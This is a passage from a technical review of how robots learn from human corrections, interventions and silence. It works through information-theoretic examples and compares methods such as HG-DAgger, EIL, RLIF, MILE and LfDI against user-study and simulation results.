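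However, the robot in this study had only one unknown weight per task, so it had to learn how much the laptop mattered, but not whether a correction was about the laptop, the height or something else.

### How many bits a push is worth

To measure how well a push separates the four complaints, suppose the teacher has one possible push for each: away from the laptop, down towards the desk, in towards a more direct path, and back against the direction of travel. The backward push fits the model poorly, because Losey and colleagues say that wishes about timing need a different way of inferring the intended path. The example still assumes the robot can recognise this push.

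A teacher who never errs makes the matching push, which rules out the other three complaints and conveys two bits. If the teacher makes the right push 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time, the push has an entropy of $-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 3(0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 1.36$ bits even when the complaint is known. The robot gains the remaining 0.64 bits. The same calculation gives the other values for pushes below, next to those for an evenly split comparison:

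| How often the teacher is right | One push out of four | One comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 bits | 1.00 bit |
| 90% | 1.37 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 70% | 0.64 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 60% | 0.40 bits | 0.03 bits |

The push conveys more than the comparison in every row, but the same person may not be equally accurate at pushing and comparing. Someone who picks the better of two videos 90% of the time may well push a heavy arm in the right direction only 60% of the time, and that push conveys less than the comparison. The push would have to be right about 66% of the time to convey as much.

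Part of this drop in accuracy comes from the larger number of options rather than from clumsiness. Suppose the right option is worth one point more than each wrong one, and $\beta$ is 2.2. The teacher is then right 90% of the time in a comparison, but only 75% of the time when choosing among four pushes, three of them wrong, with the same $\beta$. The push still conveys more information than the comparison, at 0.79 bits, so a correction loses its advantage only if pushing also lowers $\beta$.

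The pattern of the errors also matters. If a teacher who errs 30% of the time always confuses the same two pushes, such as "away from the laptop" and "towards a more direct path", and confuses the other two only with each other, a push conveys about 1.12 bits. But the robot can extract that information only if it knows which pushes the teacher confuses.

Losey and colleagues measured force, contact time and learned weights, which do not show how often people make the right push. That rate probably varies with how hard the person tries. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues had 60 people each supervise an arm through 64 attempts at placing coloured shapes in matching holes. People who put more physical effort into a correction made it more precisely. A teacher who starts a session above the 66% mark may therefore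 fall below it when tired or hurried.

### Pushes the teacher could not have made

The two-bit figure also assumes that the teacher could make any of the four pushes. Suppose the teacher is sitting where only two are possible, away from the laptop and down towards the desk. Teachers whose complaint matches one of these pushes make that push, and teachers with the other two complaints choose between them at random. After a push away from the laptop, there is a 50% chance that the complaint is about the laptop, a 25% chance that it is about path length and a 25% chance that it is about speed, so the push conveyed half a bit. A robot that assumes all four pushes were possible will be certain that the complaint is about the laptop, and it will be wrong half the time.

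In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) describe a person steering an assistive arm with a joystick, who wants to keep a cup of coffee upright but cannot avoid spilling at least three quarters of it. If the robot assumes the person could have spilled none, it concludes that they meant to spill the coffee. They prove that, with an infallible teacher, a robot may become certain of the wrong reward if it overestimates what the teacher can do, but will at worst learn nothing if it underestimates this. They recommend erring on the low side, by comparing what the teacher did only with similar or simpler alternatives.

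Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, suggest the opposite, that the robot should assume a large set of choices. They simulated people demonstrating routes across grids with lava, while the robot made various mistakes about which routes were available to them. The worst results came when the robot's assumed set included a better route than any the person could take and also left out some routes the person could take. The person's choice could then be the worst in the robot's set, which led the robot to infer the opposite of the truth. The robot lost an average of 2.06 points of reward in these cases, compared with 0.23 when its set contained all the person's available routes plus others.

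Both results concern demonstrations, so neither is conclusive for pushes. The average loss of 2.06 comes from 24 simulated cases and is due largely to a few very large losses, one of almost 25 points. The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake. In the simulations, a robot that assumed too few options tended to be overconfident, but Jonnavittula and Losey prove that such a robot will be too cautious. Their proof covers only teachers who never err, while the simulated robot allowed for errors.

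For pushes, the advice of Jonnavittula and Losey seems the better starting point. Many people are not strong enough or well enough placed to move a robot arm as they would like, and if the robot learns too little from a push, the person only has to push again. The robot also cannot rely on waiting for the teacher to reveal what is possible. In one of their calculations, a fairly reliable teacher can only tilt the cup or turn it over, and even after 50 demonstrations the robot has at most a 29% chance of having seen the cup turned over.

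### When a push changes too much

An arm with seven joints is hard to move in exactly one direction. A teacher who pulls it away from the laptop may also lift the cup by accident. The update rule then raises the weights on both height and clearance, so the robot carries the cup higher from then on, and the teacher has to push it back down.

In 2018 Bajcsy and colleagues proposed letting each push change only one weight. Losey and colleagues explain that the robot should ideally work out how adjusting each weight alone would shift the planned path, then pick the weight whose shift best matches the push. This takes too long during a push, so the robot scales all features to be equally sensitive and picks the one that changed most. The teacher can still correct several features, one after another.

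The first test of this used a simulated person who wanted the cup lower but also tended to pull it towards their own body. When all weights could change at once, the person had to correct the robot during 5.2 time steps on average, compared with 3.6 when only one weight could change. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, both versions behaved identically.

The results were less clear when 12 people taught a real robot arm. In the task where the cup was both too high and at the wrong angle, changing one weight at a time brought the learned weights significantly closer to the true ones. Where only the height was wrong, the method preserved the cup's angle but learned the height significantly less well. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people felt they had less to undo, but they did not use significantly less time or force.

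Surprisingly, the method did worse at teaching a single feature, the case that best fits its assumption. This is probably because an accidental tilt sometimes changed the angle more than the intended correction lowered the height. The robot then learned only about the angle, whereas under the original rule it would have learned something about both.

Choosing one feature also fails when two features change together, however skilfully the teacher pushes. Ngui and colleagues put a cup next to a laptop, where only the laptop needed avoiding, and trained several models on motions that led the arm away from it. All the models learned to avoid the area where the two objects had been, and none identified the laptop as the object to avoid. When the training data showed the laptop moving instead of the arm, one model learned something close to the right rule. The researchers generated the data themselves,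 so it is not yet known whether people would think of moving the laptop.

### When the robot has no matching feature

The teacher may care about something that none of the robot's features measures, such as a paper notebook on the desk. The update rule can't represent this, so it attributes the push to whichever known features happened to change.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot check how well its features explain a push before learning from it. The robot calculates the gentlest push $u^*$ that would have changed its known features by the same amount as the actual push $u$. It then estimates the rationality coefficient as

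$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,\big(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\big)}$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions a push can have. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, which is about the most efficient way to lower it, so $\hat\beta$ is high. Someone who pushes mostly sideways and lowers the cup a little in passing was probably after something else. If a push has a strength of 5 and a strength of 4.9 would have been enough, $\hat\beta$ is about 16 times as high as it would be if 3 had been enough.

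The robot converts $\hat\beta$ into a probability that its features explain the push, and makes a smaller weight update when that probability is low. Bobu and colleagues calibrated this conversion on pushes from people they had told what to correct. In one of their examples, the robot's only feature is the distance to the table, and the person keeps pushing to hold a mug upright. With a fixed $\beta$, the robot wrongly infers a preference about the table and swings up and down, whereas with the estimated $\beta$ it largely ignores the pushes and moves smoothly.

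The person still doesn't get an upright mug. The method limits the damage, but it also ignores a clumsy push about a feature the robot does have, since that push is inefficient too. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can also accept a push it should ignore. If the notebook is right beside the laptop, a push away from the notebook looks like an efficient push away from the laptop, and the robot confidently learns the wrong thing. The more features a robot has, the more often one of them will fit a push by coincidence. Only further pushes in different situations can then show that no single set of weights explains them all.

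In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a robot that can't explain a correction well infers that it is missing a feature and asks the teacher for *feature traces*. The teacher starts the arm where the missing feature is strongest, for example with the cup directly over the notebook, and guides it to where the feature is absent. The robot assumes that the feature decreases steadily along the way and trains a neural network to reproduce that ordering. A trace of 20 states orders 190 pairs, so it works like a large batch of comparisons, though they are far from independent. The teacher must be able to isolate the feature, which the researchers consider a fair assumption because the teacher has just tried to correct it.

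The robot then adds the new feature to its reward function and learns a weight for it. According to *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a later account of the method, the resulting reward generalises better than one a deep network learns directly from raw states.

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) uses no predefined features. It trains a neural network to score the teacher's corrected stretch of motion above slightly altered versions that the system generates. This removes the risk of a missing feature, but the choice set is still a guess, because training treats the altered versions as alternatives the teacher rejected, and the teacher may never have considered them.

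### When a correction is only good enough

The choice model assumes the teacher was trying to produce the best path available. But someone who yanks a tipping cup up and away from the keyboard is only trying to prevent a spill.

Jeon and colleagues describe a weaker interpretation for such cases, called *improvement*, which assumes only that the corrected path is better than the planned one. This turns the correction into a comparison, as several recent methods do, and so it conveys at most one bit of information on average.

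For a single push, the loss can be much larger. Suppose the corrected path is farther from the laptop and otherwise the same. An infallible teacher whose complaint is about the laptop would always choose it, while a teacher with any of the other three complaints would be indifferent and choose it half the time. The probability of the laptop complaint therefore rises only from 25% to 40%. The robot gains less than a tenth of a bit from the push, which would have conveyed two bits as a choice among four.

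Under this interpretation, side effects can even help. If the corrected path is also longer, a teacher who was complaining that the original path was roundabout would have rejected the correction. The probability of the laptop complaint therefore rises to 50%, and the robot gains half a bit of information.

The update rule of Bajcsy and colleagues also assumes less than the model behind it. After the approximation, it depends only on the difference between the corrected path and the planned one, not on any of the other pushes. It moves the weights in a sensible direction as long as the correction was an improvement. But a larger change to the path moves the weights further, so a panicked yank affects them more than a considered nudge. A robot that treated the yank as a deliberate correction would start carrying every cup high above the desk.

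### Copying the teacher instead

A robot can also learn from corrections without inferring a reward. During a takeover, it records what its sensors detect and what the teacher does at each instant, and it trains its policy to act the same way in the same situations.

A well-known weakness of copying full demonstrations is that they contain few examples of recovering from mistakes, because a skilled teacher rarely makes them. Suppose a policy errs on 1% of steps in familiar situations, and the task has 100 steps. If the robot stays in familiar situations after each error, it makes one error per run on average. But if the first error puts it in a situation so unfamiliar that it errs on every later step, the average is about 37.

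Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in 2011. The robot runs its own policy, the teacher gives the right action for each state the robot reached, and the robot retrains on all the labels collected so far. After several rounds, the data covers the situations the robot encounters. In the worst case, the total loss from errors grows with the square of the task's length when the robot only copies demonstrations, but in proportion to the length with DAgger, provided that the teacher can recover easily from a single error.

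Labelling is awkward for a person, however, because they have to say how far to turn the wheel while the policy drives the car. In 2019 Kelly and colleagues introduced HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger). The teacher watches the car drive, takes over when it seems about to get into trouble, steers it back to safety and returns control. HG-DAgger adds only the actions from these takeovers to the training data. The teacher can feel the car respond, and the data concentrates on situations the policy handles badly.

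Copying avoids most of the difficulties described above. It needs no features, no choice set and no planner. A rescue also causes less confusion, because the robot learns it as a response to that emergency rather than as a sign of how it should always move. These advantages are considerable for tasks such as fitting a plug into a socket, where few people could list the relevant features.

But the recorded actions don't include the teacher's reasons. A policy trained on takeovers near the laptop may have learned to avoid the laptop or to avoid the left side of the desk, and both fit the data equally well until someone moves the laptop. A robot with a learned reward can replan when the laptop moves, but one that copies actions needs recordings with the laptop in enough different places. And if the teacher is inconsistent, sometimes steering the cup to the left of the laptop and sometimes to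 the right, a policy that learns the average action will carry the cup straight over the laptop.

Mehta and Losey compared their reward-learning method with imitation methods that also combine several kinds of feedback. In their user study, the robot moved more as people intended when it learned a reward, and people preferred working with it. However, they were testing their own method, on tasks where their planner could turn a reward into a motion. Without such a planner, a robot that infers a reward from a correction has to learn by trial and error how to earn it, while a robot that copies the correction already has an action to try.

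## What the moment of an intervention, or its absence, conveys

HG-DAgger trains the robot only on what the teacher does during a takeover. It does not use when the teacher stepped in or the periods when the teacher let the robot continue on its own, though both are evidence of what the teacher wants. Below, *silence* means any stretch of supervised motion without an intervention.

Suppose the robot plans to carry the cup in four stretches. It lifts the cup too high in the first, swings wide in the second, passes the laptop in the third and rushes in the fourth. The teacher objects to one of these and presses a stop button as soon as the robot does it. Every such teacher presses the button at some point, so only the timing of the press distinguishes the complaints. Silence in the first stretch rules out the height complaint, which gives 0.42 bits. Silence in the second rules out the detour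 and adds 0.58 bits. A stop in the third then shows that the complaint is about the laptop rather than speed, which adds one more bit. The robot now has both missing bits, one of them from the two stretches in which the teacher did nothing.

People do not react that promptly. If the teacher is one stretch late half the time, the timing conveys only 1.25 bits, even if the robot allows for the delay and treats a run without a stop as a sign of the speed complaint. A robot that assumes every stop is immediate will identify the right complaint only half the time.

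### An emergency stop as a choice

In the choice model of Jeon and colleagues, a teacher with a stop button either lets the robot complete its planned path or makes it stop partway and stand still. Because the teacher has only two options, the model takes the Bradley-Terry form. A stop is therefore a comparison that the teacher makes without being asked, and the choice of whether to stop the robot conveys at most one bit on average.

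Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 5 points, and the robot is unsure whether the penalty for carrying it over the laptop is 8 points or 2. Stopping scores 0, while continuing scores −3 in the first case and 3 in the second. With $\beta = 1$, a teacher who puts the penalty at 8 stops the arm 95% of the time, and one who puts it at 2 stops it 5% of the time. If the robot initially considers the two penalties equally likely, it assigns 95% probability to the higher one after a stop and 95% to the lower one if the teacher doesn't intervene, so either outcome gives it 0.72 bits of information about the penalty.

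Silence still doesn't imply approval. The model compares the plan with standing still, which never delivers the coffee, so a teacher can dislike a path but prefer it to the alternative. If delivery were worth 20 points, both teachers would almost always let the arm continue, and their silence would convey almost nothing about the laptop.

Jeon and colleagues add that which kind of feedback a teacher chooses is itself informative. If a teacher stops the arm when they could have corrected it by pushing it aside, that suggests stopping suited the situation better.

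A robot can also count the same silence too many times. Suppose a teacher with a serious complaint has a 5% chance of pressing the button in any tenth of a second. The chance that this teacher stays silent for six seconds is about 5%, so a robot that treats each tenth of a second as a separate choice will nearly rule the complaint out. But if there is a one-in-five chance that the teacher is looking at a phone, the probability of six silent seconds rises to about 24%, and it stays above 20% however long the robot waits. The robot should count all those moments of silence as roughly one piece of evidence, because a single distraction can explain them all.

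### Good enough, or below the threshold

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, use silence and interventions to set limits on the robot's estimate of how good its actions are. The quantity they limit is the *action value* $Q(s,a)$, the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well from then on. In its simplest form, the idea is

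$$Q(s,a) \ge B \ \text{ if the teacher stays silent}, \qquad Q(s,a) < B \ \text{ if the action leads to an intervention}$$

where $B$ is the lowest value the teacher tolerates. The robot adjusts its estimates until they break as few of these constraints as possible. It also learns from the teacher's actions during the takeover, as in HG-DAgger.

The first constraint is deliberately weak. A driver who doesn't intervene while the car travels slightly left of the centre of its lane indicates only that the position is acceptable, not that it is the best one. The robot can therefore keep any behaviour the teacher tolerates, even if the teacher would have driven differently. This kind of feedback is also plentiful, because every supervised step without an intervention provides it and the teacher only has to watch.

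Spencer and colleagues tested the method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), with a human expert on a simulated and a real driving task. The car learned from scratch to avoid collisions after a few hundred samples (about one minute) of expert control.

The constraints depend on the teacher watching, applying a consistent threshold and reacting quickly. The robot also needs a rule for how far back to look for the mistake, because the action immediately before an intervention often didn't cause the problem. EIL labels the states in a short window before the intervention as bad, which can miss the mistake if the window is too short or mislabel acceptable behaviour if it is too long.

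### Penalising whatever led to an intervention

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, avoid choosing a window by turning interventions into a reward. RLIF stands for reinforcement learning from intervention feedback. In reinforcement learning, a robot tries different actions and gradually comes to favour those that lead to more reward. Here the reward is

$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the teacher intervenes at the next step} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

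The learning algorithm assigns part of the penalty for an intervention to the actions that came before it. If it discounts future penalties by 10% per step, an action that guarantees an intervention ten steps later receives about a third of the full penalty. Actions that often precede interventions end up with low values, while the values of actions that preceded one only by chance recover as the robot gathers more runs in which those actions did no harm.

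Luo and colleagues use the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision to show how learning to avoid interventions differs from copying them. A car that copies the driver learns to slam on the brakes, while one that tries to avoid interventions can learn to keep its distance, which the driver never demonstrated. The method is based on the idea that detecting a mistake is often easier than correcting it well.

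Their model of the teacher separates these two abilities. The teacher acts according to one policy, which may be poor, but judges actions by a reference value function $Q_{\text{ref}}$, which may be much better:

$$P(\text{intervene} \mid s) = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } Q_{\text{ref}}(s, a_{\text{teacher}}) > Q_{\text{ref}}(s, a_{\text{robot}}) + \delta \\ 1-p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The tolerance $\delta$ is how much worse the robot's action must be before the teacher reacts. The value of $p$ is close to one, for example 0.95. This teacher occasionally misses a bad action or interrupts a good one.

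Under this model, and if the teacher would not normally interrupt their own behaviour or the reference behaviour, Luo and colleagues prove that the learned policy $\tilde\pi$ falls short of the best possible policy by at most

$$V^* - V^{\tilde\pi} \le \min\{V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{\text{teacher}}\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Each $V$ is a policy's expected total reward, $\epsilon$ measures how often the learned policy departs from the teacher's or the reference actions, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The corresponding limit for DAgger replaces the minimum with the teacher's own shortfall. RLIF therefore has the better guarantee when the teacher drives badly but judges driving well. These guarantees describe worst cases, so they do not prove that RLIF will do better on every task.

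Luo and colleagues tested RLIF in simulation with teachers of three skill levels per task. The table gives average scores, on a scale where 100 is the level of a reference expert:

| Simulated task | RLIF, teacher judges by value | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen in a robot hand | 78 | 35 | 54 |
| Two-legged walking | 104 | 67 | 37 |
| One-legged hopping | 109 | 91 | 49 |

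The gap was widest with the weakest teachers. A hopping robot whose teacher scored about 15 reached 108 under RLIF and 25 under HG-DAgger. The random column is a control in which the timing of interventions is unrelated to the robot's mistakes. Scores fell on every task with random timing, so the timing carried information. But on the hopping task they fell only from 109 to 91, so something other than well-timed interventions must account for much of that result. Performance also dropped when the simulated teacher judged actions less accurately.

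With a human operator and a real robot arm, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimetres of tolerance, succeeding every time after six rounds and about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate after seven rounds.

However, no part of the reward refers to the task. An arm that holds the cup without moving is penalized only if the teacher treats standing still as a reason to step in. People do seem to step in when a robot stalls. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with steering robots supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned, and the arm made less progress just before takeovers than at other times.

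The same logs support the view that people judge better than they act. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. Treated as a comparison label with that accuracy, each of the person's actions would carry between 0.001 and 0.12 bits of information.

### What the teacher expects the robot to do

RLIF's model has the teacher react to the action the robot is taking. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, point out that a person supervising a moving arm usually has to decide before seeing the next action. The teacher therefore relies on a *mental model*, written $\hat\pi$, of what the robot is likely to do. MILE, short for model-based intervention learning, gives the probability of an intervention as

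$$P(\text{intervene} \mid s, a_h) = \Phi\Big(Q(s,a_h) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[Q(s,a')\big] - c\Big)$$

where $a_h$ is the action the teacher would take, $c$ is the effort of taking over, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. This is a *probit* model, a close relative of the exponential choice model.

Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. If the jar is glass, the teacher's action might be worth 3 points more than the action they expect from the robot. If the effort of taking over, $c$, is 1, the teacher steps in with probability $\Phi(2)$, or 98%. If the jar is plastic and the difference is only half a point, the probability is 31%. If taking over becomes harder and $c$ rises to 3, the probability is only 50% even for the glass jar.

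A teacher may therefore let the robot continue because it is doing well, because the stakes are low, because taking over is too much trouble, or because the teacher wrongly expects the robot to do the right thing. Under Spencer and colleagues' constraint, all four cases would count as evidence that the action was good enough.

The formula seems to require the reward function, which the robot doesn't have. Korkmaz and Bıyık remove it by assuming that the teacher chooses actions according to the exponential model with $\beta = 1$. The difference in value between two actions then equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities:

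$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,a') = \ln \pi_h(a \mid s) - \ln \pi_h(a' \mid s)$$

The robot can therefore work with the teacher's policy $\pi_h$ alone. It trains two neural networks, one for that policy and one for the mental model, to predict when the teacher intervenes and what the teacher then does. Steps without an intervention also train both networks, because predicting an intervention at such a step counts as an error. After training, the robot discards the mental model and follows its estimate of the teacher's policy.

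MILE matched or beat every other method on four simulated tasks, with the same number of interventions for each method. These tests favoured MILE because the simulated teachers decided when to intervene using the same model that MILE assumes. In a fairer test, a human teacher supervised a real robot arm as it learned to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. The starting policy had been trained on 120 demonstrations but still could not do the task. After four rounds of three supervised runs each, MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while the three imitation methods improved little.

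Korkmaz and Bıyık also tested the formula on real people. Ten participants supervised the same task and intervened around 30–40% of the time. MILE predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained directly on earlier interventions, and better than always predicting no intervention. The participants had watched three runs of the robot beforehand, which helped them form accurate expectations. The method assumes that people's expectations are accurate, which Korkmaz and Bıyık name as a limitation. They also acknowledge that their formula uses only the current state, while a person may wait a few seconds to see whether the robot recovers.

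### Do people step in when, and only when, the robot errs?

Wang and colleagues tested this premise in their shape-placing study. Half of the 60 participants had a competent robot, on course to succeed in 75% of its 64 attempts, and the other half had an incompetent one, on course to succeed in 25%. The robot was following a script, but participants believed that it was learning from them and that its successes would raise their pay.

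| Published measure | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Missed corrections, as a share of failures | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Unnecessary corrections, as a share of successes | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Failures, as a share of uncorrected attempts | 4.1% | 7.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. The timing of the corrections fits this explanation. When the robots moved in an efficient or easily readable way, people corrected the competent robot with about 15% of its path left and the incompetent one with less than 5% left.

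However, the percentages in the table are inconsistent. The incompetent robot had 1,440 planned failures and 480 planned successes. If people missed 11.3% of the failures and corrected 2.0% of the successes, about 160 failures and 470 successes went uncorrected. Failures would then make up 26% of uncorrected attempts, not the reported 4.1%.

The first and third rows may have been swapped. If people missed 4.1% of the incompetent robot's failures and 7.1% of the competent robot's, the 1,411 and 539 corrections that Wang and colleagues counted would mean that failures made up 11.6% and 2.5% of uncorrected attempts. Those figures are close to the 11.3% and 2.8% in the first row. The second row would probably be the share of corrections that were unnecessary, and people would have corrected about 6% of either robot's successful attempts. On this reading, people overlooked a larger share of the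 competent robot's failures, as Wang and colleagues had predicted before the study.

A robot that has to interpret silence needs to know how likely it is that an uncorrected attempt was a failure. If the robot fails with probability $f$, and the teacher misses a share $m$ of failures and needlessly corrects a share $u$ of successes, then

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{m f}{m f + (1-u)(1-f)}$$

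With the published labels, this is 26% for the incompetent robot and 1% for the competent one. With the first and third rows swapped, it is about 12% and 2.5%. In both cases, silence is better evidence of success from the competent robot, largely because it fails less often. Wang and colleagues instead recommend that learning algorithms trust silence less when the robot is highly competent, but only the third row as printed supports this.

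Under either reading, the choice between stepping in and staying silent carried about half a bit of information about whether the attempt would fail, out of the 0.81 bits needed to be certain. This signal is useful and comes with every attempt. But a robot that treats silence as a firm constraint would wrongly accept the failures among the incompetent robot's uncorrected attempts, which made up between an eighth and a quarter of them. Robots that are still learning tend to be incompetent, so the error is largest when they most need the data. It is safer to treat silence as probabilistic evidence, weighted according to the robot's own record of failures.

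### What timing adds to the correction itself

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* tests whether the timing of a correction can also help a robot identify which hole the person has in mind. It uses data from the same shape-placing task, with 120 participants and 3,585 corrections.

The reasoning runs backwards from the moment to the goal. Suppose the arm approaches a row of holes, passes the blue one and continues towards the red one. Someone who wants the shape in the blue hole has little reason to act until the arm passes it, while someone who wants it in the red hole has no reason to act at all. The researchers trained a neural network to predict when a person would intervene for any given path and goal. The robot can then score each possible goal $g$ by how well it explains the moment $t_c$ at which the person actually stepped in:

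$$P(g \mid t_c, \xi) \propto P(t_c \mid g, \xi)$$

They compared this estimate with a second estimate, based on where the person first grabbed the gripper and how the person began to move it, and with a weighted combination of the two. For corrections that began before the last tenth of the robot's path, the combination was significantly more accurate than either estimate alone. A robot could therefore start helping before the person had finished the correction.

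Timing did not help in two situations. When the data included corrections from the last tenth of the path, adding timing made the estimate worse than using location alone. By then people usually grabbed the gripper close to the goal, so its location already indicated the goal. Once the robot knew where the person had let go of the gripper, timing added nothing at any stage, because people released it almost exactly at the goal.

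The first exception matters because most corrections came late. In a later study based on the same data, Wang and Fitzgerald found only 876 corrections in the first 90% of the robot's path, about a quarter of the total. Timing therefore helped with the minority that came early. The researchers suspect that it could help more in complex tasks, where the end of a correction reveals less. For example, a person who moves the cup away from the laptop and lets go in mid-air has not shown where the cup belongs.

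The study also found that a network using seven features of the robot's motion, such as its direction and consistency, predicted interventions better than one using only the path's efficiency. The study concludes that people respond to how the motion has developed and not only to the current state. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that MILE does not account for this.

### When the teacher steps in late

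A late intervention blurs the timing and also changes what the correction can teach. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) describes a robot that drifts off its path towards a tree. If the teacher takes over just before the crash, the recorded actions show how to steer away from a tree at close range, but not how to stay on the path, because the teacher did nothing while the robot was drifting. A robot that copies those actions learns to recover, but it will keep drifting and needing rescue.

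Prompt interventions taught a simulated humanoid more than late ones did, even though late rescues might seem useful practice for emergencies. Zhu and colleagues trained the humanoid with HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data from prompt, average and late interventions, and it earned average rewards of 4,165, 3,714 and 3,343 respectively.

Their solution, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), assumes that the teacher keeps a running total of the robot's errors and steps in when the total over the last $w$ steps exceeds a threshold $\alpha$:

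$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c(s_i, a_i) > \alpha$$

Here $c$ is the cost of each action in the teacher's eyes. A distracted teacher has a higher threshold for intervening than an attentive one. The robot has no access to the costs, but it can rank some segments by them. Suppose one segment triggered an intervention at threshold 3, and the teacher stayed silent through another at threshold 2. The first segment's cost is above 3 and the second's is at most 2, so the first is worse. If the intervention had come at threshold 1 and the silence at threshold 4, the robot could not rank them. An attentive teacher's silence therefore conveys more than a distracted teacher's.

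The robot trains a neural network on these ranked pairs to predict costs, using the Bradley-Terry model. It then trains its policy to copy the teacher during takeovers and to choose low-cost actions everywhere else, including in the moments before a takeover, so it can learn to avoid the drift.

In addition to using the ranked pairs, Zhu and colleagues added random errors to the teacher's recorded actions and trained the network to rate larger errors as worse. Without this step, 99% of runs on a simulated highway ended early because the car crashed or left the road.

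With human teachers and the full method, the results on three simulated driving tasks were as follows:

| Runs that ended early | LfDI | HG-DAgger | EIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 34% | 85% | 100% |
| Roundabout | 24% | 36% | 30% |
| Intersection | 40% | 45% | 44% |

With LfDI, the car also travelled almost twice as far on the highway as it did with HG-DAgger, though slightly more slowly. The highway task had the most data, with over 2,200 interventions. The gain was much smaller at the intersection, where other simulated cars often crashed and blocked the road. LfDI completed the turn there no more often than HG-DAgger.

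EIL failed on the highway, whereas a minute of driving was enough for Spencer and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to the teacher's delays, which lead EIL to label dangerous behaviour as good because the teacher has not yet reacted. They tried windows of 5 and 30 steps, and neither worked well. In the humanoid test, a program replaced the human teacher because the humanoid was too difficult for people to control. With 150 late interventions, LfDI earned 3,863 points and HG-DAgger earned 3,344.

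LfDI requires the teacher's threshold, so teachers must report their own delay. After each intervention, they rated how serious the situation had become on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash they could no longer prevent. LfDI's performance depends on the quality of these ratings. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with the delay level the teacher had been asked to aim for, the share of highway runs that ended early rose from 34% to 58%, which was still lower than with the other methods.

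That target rose as the car improved, on the assumption that people relax when a robot does well. But participants in Wang and colleagues' study stepped in earlier with the competent robot than with the incompetent one, so a designer cannot safely infer the delay from the robot's skill. Asking the teacher can also be unreliable. Zhu and colleagues assume that people know in hindsight roughly how late they were, but a teacher who was looking away when the drift began saw only the end of it.

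## What unlimited feedback of each kind leaves undetermined

Even with unlimited comparisons or corrections from a teacher who is always attentive and never errs, a robot might not learn the teacher's reward function, because several reward functions can agree with every answer such a teacher could give. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons leave fewer possible reward functions than unlimited corrections do, but much of that advantage makes no difference to what the robot does.

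### The volume of the feasible region

For an infallible teacher and a linear reward, a dataset $D$ of feedback leaves this feasible region:

$$F(D) = \{\, w : \|w\| \le 1,\;\; w \cdot (\Phi(\xi^+) - \Phi(\xi^-)) \ge 0 \;\text{ for every pair in } D \,\}$$

Here $\xi^+$ is the better trajectory of a pair and $\xi^-$ the worse one. The limit on the length of $w$ only keeps the region finite. Larian and colleagues measure ambiguity by the region's volume. With two features, the region is a wedge of a disc, and its volume is the share of the disc that the wedge covers.

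In an earlier example, two answers showed that the teacher valued a centimetre of clearance at three to five times a centimetre of path. The answer that set the lower limit leaves half the disc. The answer that set the upper limit makes an unusually large cut, reducing that half to a wedge of about 7 degrees, or 2% of the disc. A robot that treated all the weights in the half as equally likely would have given that second answer a 4% chance.

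The number depends on the units. If the robot measures clearance in millimetres instead, the same two answers leave 2.7% of the disc. So volumes mean little on their own, but they are useful for comparing kinds of feedback on the same features.

### Comparisons across starting points

A teacher can compare runs that start in different states, such as one from the left of the desk and one from the right. A correction, as Larian and colleagues define it, compares a motion with a changed version of itself, so both versions start in the same state. Every correction is therefore a comparison the teacher could have given, and unlimited comparisons impose all the constraints that unlimited corrections do, plus the rankings between different starts. The region they leave undetermined is strictly smaller if some ranking between different starts doesn't already follow from the rankings within each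 start.

By the same reasoning, comparisons leave less undetermined than the other kinds of feedback. A demonstration shows that the best path is better than every alternative from the same start, but it doesn't rank two mediocre paths. An emergency stop compares a run only with its own halted version. In a small gridworld with two features, unlimited comparisons left the smallest region undetermined, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

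The proofs are short because the results follow almost directly from the definitions. The definitions treat a correction as a restricted comparison, so no number of corrections can reveal more about a person's intent than unlimited comparisons can.

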